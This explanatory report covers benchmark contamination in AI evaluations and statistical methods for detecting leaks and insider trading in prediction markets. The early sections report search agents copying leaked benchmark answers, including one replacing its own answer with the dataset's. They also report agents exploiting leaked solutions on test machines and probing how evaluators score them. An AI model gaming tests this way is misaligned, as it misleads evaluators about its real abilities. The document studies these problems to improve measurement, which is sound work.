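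The researchers logged the address of every page the agents retrieved and marked an answer as contaminated if any address was on Hugging Face, a site for sharing models and datasets, and contained the benchmark's name. By this count, the agents retrieved a copy of the benchmark for about 3.4% of the questions in Humanity's Last Exam, 1.0–1.2% in SimpleQA and 1.9–4.2% in GPQA. The study's headline figure of 3% fits Humanity's Last Exam best. The check misses copies on other sites. It can also raise false alarms, because it identifies Humanity's Last Exam by the letters "hle", which also appear in the address of any dataset with "athletes" in its name.

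On Humanity's Last Exam, Sonar Deep Research was about 20 percentage points more accurate on contaminated questions than on the rest. The contaminated questions might have been easier, so the researchers reran them with Hugging Face blocked, and accuracy fell by about 15%. In some logs, an agent worked out its own answer and then replaced it with the one in the dataset. On GPQA, finding a copy of the dataset did not improve accuracy overall, probably because the agents could already answer most of the questions without searching.

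If the 15% means percentage points, a 15-point rise in accuracy on 3% of the questions raises the total score by only 0.03 × 15 = 0.45 points, or about 11 questions in 2,500. That is about half the standard error of a 25% score on a test of that length. In 2025 OpenAI's o3 led o4-mini by 2.2 points on Humanity's Last Exam, so a leak of this size could not have reversed their order. But the two leading models without web access, Grok 4 and GPT-5, were only 0.1 points apart, and a 0.45-point gain would be enough to reverse theirs.

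Even then, the order changes only if one rival benefits more than the other. Han and colleagues also tried search agents from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, which almost never retrieved a Hugging Face page. Perplexity's agents would therefore have gained nearly the full 0.45 points relative to them.

Hugging Face may not be the main source of leaks. Blocking it throughout the test lowered scores far less than switching off search, which cut Sonar Deep Research's score on Humanity's Last Exam to about a third. Most of the gain from search came from other sites, but the experiment can't distinguish research there from copied answers. Allowing only pages dated before each benchmark's release lowered scores on Humanity's Last Exam and SimpleQA. Later pages evidently helped, though some of them may have been legitimate sources. Some may also have got through the date filter, as they do in backtests.

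### Copied answers to medical exam questions

Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Search-Time Contamination in Deep Research Agents*, examined the content of web pages as well as their addresses. They gave questions from six medical benchmarks to Tongyi DeepResearch, an Alibaba agent that searches the web repeatedly before it answers. They recorded when a search returned a site that hosts benchmarks or exam questions, and when the agent opened a page with the question's text or with both the question and the answer. A language model judged whether each page gave the answer away.

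| Benchmark | Questions | Agent found the answer | Score without search | Score with search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MedMCQA | 2,089 | 24.3% | 72.5% | 87.3% |
| MMLU (medical part) | 544 | 7.7% | 92.0% | 94.9% |
| Medbullets | 298 | 3.0% | 73.2% | 76.2% |
| MedQA | 1,273 | 2.7% | 89.0% | 91.3% |
| Humanity's Last Exam (part) | 149 | 2.0% | 15.4% | 24.8% |
| MedXpertQA | 2,450 | 0.9% | 28.5% | 40.6% |

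The study reports that contamination inflates scores by up to 4%. That figure seems to come from the 149 questions from Humanity's Last Exam. The agent scored 24.8% on all of them and 20.8% on the 77 for which its searches returned no benchmark site. These are different sets of questions, and chance alone could easily produce a gap of that size. The agent found an explicit answer to only three of the 149, which added at most two percentage points to its score, even if it would have got all three wrong without help.

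On MedMCQA the true figure may be higher than 4%. Exam-preparation sites and forums have copied these questions for years, and the agent found the answers to 507 of them and got 95% of those right. The leaks added about 2.5 percentage points to its total score if it would otherwise have got 84% of those questions right, which was its accuracy when it found a benchmark site but neither the question nor the answer. They added 5.4 points if it would have got 72% right, its score on the whole test without search. Both estimates are uncertain because the leaked questions may differ from the others in difficulty.

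Search can raise an agent's score even when the agent doesn't copy answers. On MedXpertQA, the agent scored 12 points higher with search, although it found answers to fewer than 1% of the questions.

A high leak rate also doesn't necessarily inflate the score. Google's Gemini Deep Research opened pages containing both the question and the answer for 60 of 100 MedQA questions, but it scored 97% without search, so it could gain at most three points. With search, it scored 99%. Leaked answers raise scores much more on a hard test, where the model would usually have been wrong without them.

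### Solutions within an agent's reach

In many newer tests, an agent does a job, such as repairing software, on a machine with files and often a web connection. In late 2025 the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, published the results of a search through its own test logs for cheating. CAISI uses the term "solution contamination" for cases where an agent solves a task using information that the testers didn't intend it to have and that it wouldn't have in the real setting the test imitates. The information can come from the web or from the test machine. CAISI found that it had left a solution in a file that agents could open.

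CAISI rarely found models using solutions from the web. On Cybench, a set of 40 hacking challenges, it found three such cases for GPT-5, one for o3, and none for nine other models. On SWE-bench Verified, where agents repair real software, o3 looked up the existing repair in two of 498 tasks, and the other four models never did.

A few leaked solutions can matter on a short test. Two tasks out of 498 are worth 0.4 percentage points. Three out of 40 are worth 7.5 points if GPT-5 attempted each challenge once, but CAISI ran some models several times, so the effect may have been smaller.

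Unsuccessful attempts to solve tasks in unintended ways were much more common than successful ones. Agents have also tried to find out how evaluators score them. The only models CAISI caught using web solutions on Cybench were among the newest and most capable it examined, so the low counts from 2025 are a poor guide to what current agents can do.

### OpenAI's access to FrontierMath

FrontierMath is a set of very hard, mostly unpublished mathematics problems. When OpenAI announced its o3 model in December 2024, it reported a score of 25.2%, against a previous best of 2.0%. OpenAI's funding of the benchmark then became public. Many of the mathematicians who wrote the problems had not known about it, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI quietly funded independent math benchmark before setting record with o3*.

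Epoch AI, the research organisation that built FrontierMath, explained its arrangement with OpenAI in January 2025 in *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark*. OpenAI had commissioned 300 problems and owned them. It could see all the solutions except those to a holdout set of 50, which Epoch AI was still preparing, so nobody had yet tested o3 on the holdout. Epoch AI admitted it had communicated poorly. It had needed OpenAI's permission to disclose the funding, and OpenAI's promise not to train on the problems was only verbal. An OpenAI researcher replied that the company had neither trained on the problems nor used them to guide the development of o3.

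A developer that has the answer key but promises not to train on it still has some advantage, because it can test many versions of a model and release the one that scores best.

Epoch AI has since compared how OpenAI's models perform on problems whose solutions OpenAI has and on those whose solutions it lacks. The figures below come from Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4*, *New record on FrontierMath Tier 4* and *GPT-5.4 set a new record on FrontierMath*. Tier 4 contains the hardest problems.

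| Model | Problems | Solved where OpenAI has the solutions | Solved where it doesn't |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 Pro (two runs combined) | Tier 4 | 3 of 28 (11%) | 5 of 20 (25%) |
| GPT-5.2 Pro | Tier 4 | 5 of 28 (18%) | 10 of 20 (50%) |
| GPT-5.4 Pro | Tier 4 | 7 of 28 (25%) | 11 of 20 (55%) |
| GPT-5.4 Pro | Tiers 1–3 | 52% of 237 | 42% of 53 |

If OpenAI's access had helped, its models should have done better on the problems whose solutions it has than on the held-out problems. On Tier 4 they did worse every time, and Epoch AI saw no evidence of overfitting in GPT-5.2 Pro's results. That is reassuring, but the held-out problems may be easier. Running another company's models on both groups as a control would help show whether they are.

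On Tiers 1–3, GPT-5.4 Pro did ten points worse on the held-out problems. The difference is not statistically significant, but with only 53 held-out problems, the 95% confidence interval runs from a disadvantage of about 5 points to an advantage of about 25, so access could still have helped a great deal. OpenAI also has the text of those 53 problems and could pay mathematicians to solve them. The 20 held-out problems in Tier 4 are a better test because OpenAI has neither their text nor their solutions.

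### Private testing on Chatbot Arena

On Chatbot Arena, users type a request, see answers from two unnamed models and vote for the better one. The site turns the votes into a score for each model, much like a chess rating. There is no answer key to leak, but a developer can test many variants in private and publish only the best. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) reports 27 private variants from Meta shortly before it released Llama 4, and ten from Google between January and March 2025. Several of the researchers work at Cohere, which competes on the same leaderboard.

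Some variants are better than others, and choosing a better one is ordinary product development. But every score is partly luck, so the highest of many is probably too high. If the variants are equally good and their scores have a standard error of *σ*, the best score will be too high by an average of about 0.56*σ* for two variants, 1.9*σ* for 20 and 2.0*σ* for 27.

Singh and colleagues tested the simplest case by submitting the same model twice under different names. The two entries scored 1052 and 1069, and four other models ranked between them. Arena, the company that runs the site, replied that the margins of error overlapped, so the gap was ordinary noise. That is true, but a developer who can choose which score to publish can benefit from that noise. With a standard error of about 10 points, publishing the higher of two identical entries raises the score by about 6 points on average,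 and publishing the best of 27 raises it by about 20.

The two sides disagree about how much developers gain in practice. Singh and colleagues reported simulated gains of about 50 points from 20 variants in one place and about 100 points from ten in another. Arena objected that the researchers had chosen the spread between the simulated variants arbitrarily, and it estimated the gain at about 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes. Luck alone would produce a gain of that size if each of the 50 scores had a standard error of 5 points. The simulated gains are larger, apparently because the simulated variants also differ in quality.

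Arena's main defence is that luck disappears as new users vote, and that a benchmark is meant to find the best model. This answers the objection about luck, but a variant can be better at pleasing Arena's voters without being better at anything else. *Peeking Behind Closed Doors* (2025) lists overfitting to the site's popular formats and subjects as a risk.

Developers also collect the users' requests. Singh and colleagues estimated that Google and OpenAI each received about a fifth of the data, while the developers of 83 open-weight models together received 30%. Some users repeat earlier requests word for word, so developers with last month's data have already seen part of next month's test.

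The researchers tested how much such data helps by raising its share of a model's training mix from zero to 70%. The model's win rate on a related test, ArenaHard, rose from 23.5% to 49.9%. Arena pointed out that ArenaHard is a fixed set of 500 requests with an AI judge, so this result doesn't show how far the model would have risen with human voters.

Arena also denied favouring large companies, saying that it had published its testing policy in March 2024 and that any developer could submit variants. It has since adopted some of the changes its critics asked for. Its policy of 30 April 2026, set out in *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation*, treats a score from anonymous testing as preliminary until enough people have voted after the model's release. Arena also keeps a public list of the models it has retired.

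Developers may still test several variants, and the policy doesn't require them to publish scores for variants they withdraw. Singh and colleagues wanted Arena to publish every score and suggested a limit of three variants at a time. Developers receive their scores privately, so their staff are also insiders on any forecasting question about the leaderboard. Organisers should put them under an embargo.

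### What each defence covers

| Defence | Answers in training data | Answers found on the web | Solutions on the test machine | Developer's early access |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Private test set | Protects until a copy gets out | Protects until a copy gets out | No protection | Protects if the developer gets no copy |
| Marker strings | Help if copies keep them and developers check | No protection | No protection | No protection |
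| Blocked sites | No protection | Partial | No protection | No protection |
| Fresh questions | Protect against models trained earlier | Strong at first | No protection | Protect if the developer gets no preview |
| Transcript review | No protection | Catches some cases | Catches some cases | No protection |
| Outside administration | No protection | Depends on the administrator | Depends on the administrator | Helps if the rules are strict |

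A private test set gives the broadest protection and lets evaluators leave web search on. Epoch AI allows models to search during FrontierMath because the problems are not public and looking up papers is part of mathematics. GPT-5.4 Pro apparently solved one Tier 4 problem with the help of a 2011 preprint that the problem's author had never seen. Using the preprint was good research and not a leak, because the shortcut it provided didn't come from the test.

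When the answer key is secret, outsiders can't check it for errors. In June 2026 Epoch AI released an update that addressed errors in 42% of the FrontierMath problems, correcting 135 and removing 12, according to its *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)*. Mistakes on that scale could distort scores more than most of the leaks described above. A private set also stops being fully private when the evaluator sends the questions to a model on the developer's servers, so the evaluator needs a written agreement that the developer won't keep or use them.

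Marker strings, also called canary strings, are unusual strings of characters that a benchmark's makers put in its files so that developers can find those files and leave them out of training data. They take almost no effort to add, but they work only if everyone cooperates. Han and colleagues found copies of Humanity's Last Exam and GPQA from which third parties had removed the string. Both benchmarks also required users to request access on Hugging Face, but people with access still uploaded open copies.

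A blocklist stops leaks only from the sites on it. A search service that uses fewer sources isn't necessarily safer. Valyu's research agent, which seems to rely on curated sources such as the medical database PubMed, found no leaked answers to 100 MedQA questions, but its leak rate was 78% on PubMedQA, a benchmark with questions based on PubMed articles. Wang and colleagues recommend giving every agent the same closed collection of documents. The comparison is then fair if someone has checked the collection for the test questions, but it no longer measures how well an agent searches the open web.

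New questions protect a test for a while. The agent found answers to about 1% of the questions in MedXpertQA and 2% in Humanity's Last Exam, both recent, compared with 24% in the older MedMCQA. But new questions cost money, and batches may differ in difficulty, so an organiser should give all the models the same batch.

Benchmarks can also use questions that nobody has answered. Epoch AI's *About FrontierMath* describes a collection of unsolved mathematical problems whose solutions a computer can check, so no answer key exists to leak. Each problem works only until someone publishes a solution, which later models can then find.

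Transcript review catches leaks that the other defences miss, and catching one early leaves time to rerun the test. CAISI searched its logs with a language model and had people confirm every successful case it reported, but warns that the tool may have missed others. On Medbullets, the detector that Wang and colleagues used caught 83% of the cases that human reviewers identified, apparently 10 out of 12, and raised no false alarms.

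Reviewers need the full record of searches and pages, but commercial research agents often show only a summary and a list of URLs. Publishing the full record lets others check it, but also puts the questions back on the web. Han and colleagues warned of this risk but released their own logs so that others could audit the results.

Outside administration means that someone other than the developer runs the test. This prevents a developer from grading its own model, but Epoch AI and Arena, both outside administrators, still gave some developers an advantage or the chance of one. Anyone relying on an outside score should ask who paid for the test, who has seen the questions and answers, how many versions the developer tried, and whether the administrator publishes every result.

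## Testing for a leak with an event study

If people with early access to a result trade or forecast on it, the market price or crowd forecast may move before the announcement. An event study is a statistical test of whether this movement was larger than usual. The test uses only a dated record of prices or forecasts, so an organiser can run it without knowing who had the information but can't use it to identify who acted on it.

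### The method in share prices

The economist Eugene Fama credits the method to a 1969 study of stock splits that he wrote with Lawrence Fisher, Michael Jensen and Richard Roll. MacKinlay (1997), in *Event Studies in Economics and Finance*, traces it back to 1933, when James Dolley looked at 95 stock splits and counted 57 price rises and 26 falls. MacKinlay agrees that the 1969 study, along with one by Ray Ball and Philip Brown from the year before, introduced essentially the procedure that researchers still use:

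1. Fix the public-knowledge time.
2. Choose an earlier period, the estimation window, and measure how the price normally moves.
3. For each day around the event, subtract the normal change from the actual change. The remainder is the abnormal change.
4. Add up the abnormal changes over the days of interest.
5. Divide the total by its standard deviation. If daily changes are independent and have a standard deviation of *σ*, the total over *n* days has a standard deviation of *σ*√*n*. Luck alone produces a result beyond about two standard deviations 5% of the time.

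MacKinlay's example covers 600 earnings announcements by the 30 companies in the Dow Jones index between 1989 and 1993. When profits beat analysts' forecasts by more than 2.5%, the company's shares rose by an abnormal 0.97% on announcement day. They had already gained 1.00% over the previous 20 trading days.

The rise on the day was more than nine times its standard error, but the earlier drift was only about twice its standard error. MacKinlay estimated normal returns from each share's usual relationship with the stock market. With a simpler model that ignores the market, the early drift shrinks to 0.65%, little more than one standard error. Whether a slow drift counts as evidence can therefore depend on the choice of model, which barely matters for a sudden jump.

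Keown and Pinkerton (1981), in *Merger Announcements and Insider Trading Activity*, used an event study to look for leaks before takeovers. They examined daily share returns for 194 takeover targets and found significant gains up to 12 trading days before the merger was announced. They concluded that such announcements are "poorly held secrets".

Insiders probably caused some of those gains, but investors can also anticipate takeovers from public information. US investors have to disclose stakes of more than 5% in a company, and newspapers print takeover rumours. The sample also includes only companies that were the subject of a merger announcement. It leaves out companies whose shares rose on a false rumour, which makes the early gains look more like inside knowledge than they were.

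### From share prices to probabilities

Normal movement is easier to model for probabilities than for shares. Shareholders expect a return, but in a well-functioning prediction market the expected daily price change is zero, apart from small effects of fees and interest. If traders knew that a 20% price would be 25% next week, they would buy now and push the price up. The analyst therefore only has to estimate how much the price usually fluctuates.

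Probabilities are bounded, so a price of 3% can't fall by five points, and it usually moves less than a price near 50%. The analyst should therefore measure normal movement on days when the price was at a similar level. Converting probabilities to log-odds removes the bounds, but it generally introduces drift into a price that had none.

Suppose a price normally moves with a standard deviation of 2 points a day. It stands at 20% five trading days before a Yes announcement and then rises as follows (invented figures):

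| Day | Price | Change in points | Total rise | Total in standard deviations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 21% | 1 | 1 | 0.5 |
| 2 | 25% | 4 | 5 | 1.8 |
| 3 | 28% | 3 | 8 | 2.3 |
| 4 | 30% | 2 | 10 | 2.5 |
| 5 | 36% | 6 | 16 | 3.6 |

The standard deviation over five days is 2 × √5 = 4.5 points, so the 16-point rise is 3.6 standard deviations. If price changes followed a bell curve, a rise this large would happen by chance in about one five-day period in 6,000.

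That figure assumes the daily changes are independent. In crowd forecasts they are often correlated, because people read the same news but update on different days. If the correlation between one day's change and the next day's is 0.3, and it is multiplied by 0.3 again for each extra day of separation, the five-day standard deviation is 5.7 points. The same rise is then only 2.8 standard deviations.

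### Why a large rise does not prove a leak

Prediction market prices often stay still for weeks and then jump, so their changes don't follow a bell curve. A price that jumps 20 points once every hundred days on average, and otherwise stays still, also has a daily standard deviation of 2 points. About one five-day period in 20 contains such a jump, but under a bell curve a move that large would occur in roughly one in 130,000. A short estimation window makes this error worse, because a 20-day window contains no jump 82% of the time, and the analyst would conclude that the price never moves.

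An analyst who searches many markets will also find large rises that happened by chance. Even if price changes follow a normal distribution, a search of 12,000 markets, with one five-day period each, should turn up about two rises of at least 3.6 standard deviations.

Public clues can move a price as much as secrets do, and sometimes in the wrong direction. *Whether Is Not When* (Fan, Sun and Zhao, 2026) examined 180 Polymarket contracts that resolved No because their deadline passed shortly before the event happened. On 35 of them, the price had closed at 50% or higher on at least one day. The contract on a US strike on Iran by 31 January 2026 reached 78% in the middle of that month. If the strike had come two weeks after that peak, the rise would have looked like a leak.

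How markets are selected can create an upward drift even when every price is accurate. For example, 1,000 markets might start at 20%, and then a public clue lifts 200 of them to 60% and lowers the other 800 to 10%. Events happen exactly as often as these prices imply.

| Outcome | Markets | Price rose to 60% | Price fell to 10% | Average price | Average change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | 200 | 120 | 80 | 40% | +20 points |
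| No | 800 | 80 | 720 | 15% | −5 points |
| All | 1,000 | 200 | 800 | 20% | 0 |

Nobody in this example has inside information, yet the markets that resolved Yes rose by 20 points on average before the outcome was known. An analyst who studies only those markets will find a strong and misleading drift.

If an accurate price starts at *p* and its change over a period has standard deviation *s*, markets that later resolve Yes rise by *s*²/*p* on average, and those that resolve No fall by *s*²/(1 − *p*). In the five-day example, *s* is 0.045 and *p* is 0.20, so selection explains only one point of the 16. If the same fluctuations continued for 60 days, it would explain 12 points. Selection therefore matters most in long windows and volatile markets.

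### Controls, placebo dates and pooled events

The best way to correct for selection is to compare the suspected markets with similar ones whose outcomes nobody could have known in advance. The controls should match on starting price, time to the announcement, trading volume and outcome. If 20 suspected markets rose by an average of 9 points and 20 matched controls rose by 4, and all of them resolved Yes, the excess is 5 points. The controls must also receive ordinary news at a similar rate. A sports match is a poor control for a court ruling, because most of the information about a match arrives while the teams are playing.

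An analyst can check a single market with placebo dates by repeating the calculation for earlier periods when there was nothing to leak and seeing how the real period ranks among them. This method doesn't assume that the results follow a bell curve. MacKinlay describes a related rank test by Charles Corrado, which compares the event day with the other days in each share's record. But 120 days of history contain only 24 separate five-day periods. Even if the real period has the largest rise of the 25, luck would produce that result 4% of the time, so one market with this much history can't provide stronger evidence than that.

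Some analysts instead use a very narrow window, such as the 30 minutes around an announcement, and assume that nothing else moves the price in that time. Casini and McCloskey (2024), in *Identification and Estimation of Causal Effects in High-Frequency Event Studies*, point out that a trading day is made up of 30-minute windows, so if other news never moved prices within any of them, it would never move prices at all. They use days without an announcement to measure how much prices move because of other news, which is the same idea as a placebo date.

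MacKinlay's calculations support his advice against relying on a single event. If the true effect is half a standard deviation, a test at the usual 5% level detects it only 8% of the time with one event, 61% with 20 events and 94% with 50. If the effect is a quarter of a standard deviation, the test detects it only 42% of the time with 50 events.

Pooled events have to be independent. Ten contracts on the same military strike, or five questions about the same model's scores, are affected by the same news, so together they add little more evidence than one. The simplest solution is to average the results for all the questions on one event and count that average as a single observation.

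### When could the public have known?

An event study depends on correctly identifying when the information became public. If the analyst sets this time too late, ordinary trading on the news looks like a leak. Platforms' formal resolution times are often hours or days too late.

Fan and colleagues dated 208 unscheduled geopolitical events by the first web report that met the market's rules. An AI agent searched twice for the earliest report of each event, and a third search settled any disagreements. The researchers dropped events whose times still differed by more than six hours.

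A day before the first report, 56% of the events with an open market were priced at 50% or higher. The share rose to 64% six hours before the report and 78% one minute before. Leaks could explain part of this rise, but most of it came in the last six hours, and the report dates may be wrong by that much. Fan and colleagues also acknowledge that their searches may have missed earlier reports.

For comparison, all 51 central bank decisions in the study had prices of 50% or higher a day in advance. Economists can usually predict these decisions from public statements and data, so a correct early price isn't evidence of a leak.

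The analyst also has to know when the secret came into existence. The formal requirement in *Causal Inference in Financial Event Studies* (2025) is a known period before the event during which information may have leaked, with no effect on prices before that period. If insiders were already trading during the estimation window, their trades make normal movement look larger and hide the leak.

### The Information Leakage Score

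Nechepurenko, who also wrote the comparison of trading tests cited earlier, has proposed a score for single markets. *ForesightFlow*, by Nechepurenko (2026), defines the Information Leakage Score as

(price just before the news − opening price) / (outcome − opening price),

where the outcome is 1 for Yes and 0 for No. If a market opens at 20%, reaches 60% before the news and resolves Yes, the score is (0.6 − 0.2) / (1 − 0.2) = 0.5. The price has made half of its total move early. A score of 0 means that the price hadn't moved before the news, and a negative score means that it had moved the wrong way.

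*ForesightFlow*, a single-author preprint, interprets the score too strongly. It treats a score near zero as normal for an efficient market without private information, but in the example of 1,000 markets, public information alone produces an average score of 0.25, and 120 of the Yes markets score exactly 0.5. The score measures how early information from any source reached the price, so it needs the same controls as any other event study.

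Small movements can also produce high scores. One market opened at 94%, rose to 99.6% before the news and resolved Yes, so it scored 0.93 on a rise of less than six points. Nechepurenko therefore accepts only markets that open between 10% and 90%, and requires the score to stay roughly the same when the analyst shifts the news time.

The pilot study computed scores for 725 markets on politics, regulation and company announcements, and compared them with scores for 683 control markets, mostly on sports and on counts such as the number of someone's posts. Nechepurenko expected more leakage in the first group, but a larger share of the controls had positive scores. The pilot had no reliable news times, so for every market it used the price 24 hours before formal resolution.

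Nechepurenko blames this shortcut. The price 24 hours before resolution predates a sports result, which arrives close to resolution, but it often comes after a political result, which can be public days earlier.

But that explanation doesn't fit the formula. Once news is public, the price should be close to the outcome, which gives a score near 1. A late news time should therefore have made the political markets look leakier, but only 15.2% of them had a positive score. When Nechepurenko moved the news time to one or two hours before resolution, the share of positive scores fell to zero, even though prices should have been closest to the outcome by then.

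*ForesightFlow* reports an impossible score of −4.24 for one market, using the price six hours before resolution. The market was on whether Ehud Barak, a former Israeli prime minister, would be named in a release of files on Jeffrey Epstein. It opened at 17% and resolved Yes, so its score can't be lower than −0.17 / 0.83 = −0.20, even if the price falls to zero. The pilot probably has an error in its price data or calculations, so its failure to separate cases from controls is weak evidence about the score itself.

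In the same market, the score depended heavily on the timestamp. With the price from 24 hours before resolution, the score was 0.55. Nechepurenko then looked up when the relevant photographs had been published, nearly four days earlier, and got 0.57 with the price from that time. Between those two moments, the price fell to 21.6% while traders argued about whether a photograph counted, and a timestamp at that low point would have given a score of 0.06. Nechepurenko doesn't consider the case evidence of insider trading.

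### Questions with a deadline

By Nechepurenko's count, 87.5% of the documented insider cases involve questions of the form "Will this happen by that date?" The original score didn't apply to such questions, and none of the markets in his inventory of suspected insider cases qualified for it.

When a question asks whether an event will happen by a deadline, the price should fall as time passes without the event. Suppose the event has the same chance of happening each day until it occurs, and a market with 100 days to run opens at 30%. After 50 days without the event, the correct price is 1 − √0.7 ≈ 16%. If the event then happens without warning, the ordinary score is (0.16 − 0.30) / 0.70 ≈ −0.20. If insiders had pushed the price back up to 30% before the event, the score would be zero and wouldn't reveal their trading.

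Most markets fall a little each day and a few jump to 100%, so the average change is still zero, consistent with the rule that prices have no predictable drift. But an analyst who looks only at the days before an event excludes the jumps.

The remedy is to compare the price with the level it should have fallen to, which here is 16%. If insiders hold the price at 30%, the corrected score is (0.30 − 0.16) / 0.70 = 0.20.

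*Information Leakage at Population Scale*, by Nechepurenko (2026), applied the extended score to 12,708 markets, with these results:

- The study could calculate a score for only 88 of the markets. Only 12 of those scores stayed similar when the event time shifted by a short interval.
- A second search for event dates agreed exactly with the first 57.8% of the time, against a target of at least 90%. Agreement was better for military and company events (78.9%) than for formal regulatory decisions (35.7%), which pass through several stages.
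- Before correction, the median score was negative in every group. For formal regulatory decisions since 2024, the correction moved it from −0.21 to −0.02, as one would expect if the passage of time explained the fall. For regulatory announcements it stayed around −0.8, which remains unexplained.
- Of 32 markets linked to eight suspected insider cases, only one received a score. It concerned US approval of Bitcoin funds and scored 0.012, so the price had hardly moved early.

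Fourteen of the 32 markets were excluded because they depended on terms such as "strike" or "custody", which left unclear exactly when the event had occurred. These included all the markets on Venezuela and Iran, the most prominent cases.

An earlier companion paper, *Empirical Evaluation of Deadline-Resolved Information Leakage on Documented Polymarket Insider Cases* (2026), examined 18 Iran markets and found one that met all its requirements. That market scored 0.113 when the event time was taken from news reports and −0.331 when it was based on formal resolution. The larger study then excluded the market as too ambiguous.

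The correction also depends on knowing how quickly such events usually happen. *ForesightFlow* proposes to estimate this from questions where the event happened, which makes events seem to happen sooner than they usually do. The larger study replaced the constant daily chance with a more flexible curve, but Fan and colleagues found that this type of curve predicted the dates of geopolitical events less accurately than a constant chance did.

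The contract on a US strike on Iran by 28 February shows that a price can fall while suspected insiders are buying. According to Fan and colleagues, it traded near 60% on 30 January, at 20% a week before the strike and at 7% one day before. Mitts and Ofir put the market at 17% about 71 minutes before the news. If both studies describe the same contract, the price rose ten points over the final day but fell three points over the final week, so an event study of that week would have found no sign of a leak.

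### Testing forecasts of AI results and releases

In the earlier example of an unpublished benchmark score, the lab finished its test on 2 June and published the score on 12 June. Suppose people could also trade on whether the score would reach 80%. The estimation window should end on 1 June, before anyone could have known the score, and the event window should run from 2 to 11 June. The analyst has to choose both windows before looking at the prices, because trying several and keeping the most suspicious one will find leaks that don't exist.

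The next step is to search those ten days for public clues. A draft page may have appeared in search results, or users may have recognised an unnamed model on Chatbot Arena. The price will also rise just before the announcement without a leak if a strong rival model raises expectations for the whole field and prompts the lab to publish early. *Causal Inference in Financial Event Studies* warns of bias when an event's timing depends on wider movements like this.

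With normal daily movement of 2 points, the ten-day standard deviation is 6.3 points. A change has to exceed 12 points to be significant, and a leak has to move the price by 18 points to have an 80% chance of detection. Pooling several releases makes smaller leaks detectable:

| Independent releases | Average leak with an 80% chance of detection |
|---|---|
| 1 | 18 points |
| 5 | 8 points |
| 20 | 4 points |
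| 50 | 2.5 points |

These figures assume a bell curve and independent days, so the real requirements are higher. Subtracting an equal number of matched controls raises them by another 40%, because the controls fluctuate too. Few labs publish 20 comparable results in a year, so an organiser will usually have to pool results from several labs. The result then applies to the group and can't show which lab leaked.

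Questions about release dates have deadlines, so their prices fall as time passes without a release. If a platform offers several deadlines for the same release, the analyst can separate news about the date from news about whether the release will happen. Fan and colleagues do this by dividing the price for an early deadline by the price for the last one. Suppose "by 13 December" rises from 20% to 50%, while "by 31 March" stays at 80%. If the release happens by 31 March, the implied chance that it happens by 13 December has risen from 25% to 62.5%. Traders have learned something about the date, which is what a leaked launch plan would reveal. If both prices had risen in proportion, greater general optimism about the release would be a better explanation. Fan and colleagues tested the method only on geopolitical events, so its accuracy for AI releases is unknown.

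Many questions about AI attract too few forecasts for an event study. If 15 people forecast a question and their average is 70%, one insider who moves from 70% to 99% raises the average by only 1.9 points, far below the 12 points needed for significance. The median may not move at all. In a thin market, the price may stay the same for days because nobody trades, then jump when one person does, so the daily changes mostly reflect when people traded.

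An organiser can check in advance whether the test is worth running. With fewer than 19 placebo periods or control events, even the most extreme result can't reach the 5% level in a rank test. If most days bring no new forecast, the normal movement measured on those days means little. If the test finds no sign of a leak on such a question, that is no evidence that nothing leaked, and the organiser will learn more from the timing of individual accounts' forecasts.

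Even a significant result does not establish the cause. Nechepurenko notes that one person with secret information can move a price early, but so can many traders who have heard the same half-public rumour.

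## Identifying the accounts that traded on a leak

An event study can show that a price moved early, but not whose trades moved it. To find out, an analyst lists the accounts that bought the winning side before the news and looks for any that behaved differently from ordinary traders. Anyone can do this on Polymarket, but on Kalshi or a forecasting platform only the operator has the full record. Nechepurenko points out that screening accounts this way, unlike his price score, doesn't depend on a single exact news time.

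### Five signals

Mitts and Ofir screened Polymarket trades from February 2024 to February 2026, covering over 93,000 markets and nearly 50,000 wallets. They scored each wallet separately in each market, since an insider may know about one event and nothing else. The score for each of these "wallet-market pairs" combines five signals:

- The bet is large compared with other people's bets. Rich traders also place large bets.
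- The bet is large compared with the wallet's own earlier bets. An honest trader who finds a badly mispriced contract will also stake more than usual, and a new wallet has no earlier bets to compare.
- The wallet made a profit. Lucky and skilful traders do too.
- The bet came shortly before the event. In Columbia Law School's *Professor Joshua Mitts on Prediction Markets and Informed Trading*, Mitts describes this signal as trading very close to the market's expiration. If the analyst counts back from expiration, someone who trades on public news before a slow settlement can look like an insider.
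- The wallet bet almost entirely on one side. So do most people who simply have an opinion.

The screen covers only purchases and leaves out positions below $500, so it can miss an insider who places small bets. It flagged 210,718 pairs, for which Mitts and Ofir reported a 69.9% win rate and about $143 million in anomalous profit.

### What the win rate shows

Mitts and Ofir checked the 69.9% win rate with a permutation test, which shuffles the data many times, for example by swapping outcomes among bets, to see what results luck would produce. The win rate was more than 60 standard deviations above chance.

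A trader's win rate is hard to interpret without the prices they paid. Someone who buys contracts at 74 cents should win about 74% of the time without any special knowledge. Quantpedia's *Who Profits from Prediction Markets?* summarises a study by Joshua Della Vedova in which ordinary traders picked winners 51.3% of the time and still lost money.

*Different Markets, Different Regulatory Priorities* (Macey and Enriques, 2026) gives revised figures that account for prices. The 69.9% is actually the share of the 197,705 resolved pairs that made a profit. Wallets held the winning side in 75.03% of the pairs, compared with the 74.35% implied by the prices they paid. The difference is about 0.7 percentage points, or roughly 1,400 extra wins.

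If the pairs were independent, this excess would still be about seven standard deviations. But wallets that back the same side of the same market win or lose together. If the pairs came in groups of 50 that shared an outcome, the standard deviation would be about seven times as large, and the excess would be only about one standard deviation.

The flagged pairs made about $119 million more than their prices implied. The high-scoring pairs among them made $171.8 million more, and the rest made $52.8 million less. But profit is part of the score, so high-scoring pairs would tend to show higher profits than low-scoring ones even if nobody had inside information.

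Suppose 1,000 newcomers each stake $1,000 on separate events at 20 cents, and the prices are exactly right. On average, 200 of them win $4,000 each and 800 lose their stake, so the group breaks even. A screen that requires a profit of at least $1,000 flags all 200 winners and nobody else. They have a perfect record and a combined profit of $800,000, and a permutation test on those 200 accounts alone would show success far beyond chance.

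The analyst can avoid this mistake by applying the whole screen, including the profit requirement, to the simulated data. Each simulation draws one new outcome per event, using the probability implied by the market price. In this example, the simulations would also flag about 200 accounts with a combined profit of about $800,000, so the real result would no longer look unusual.

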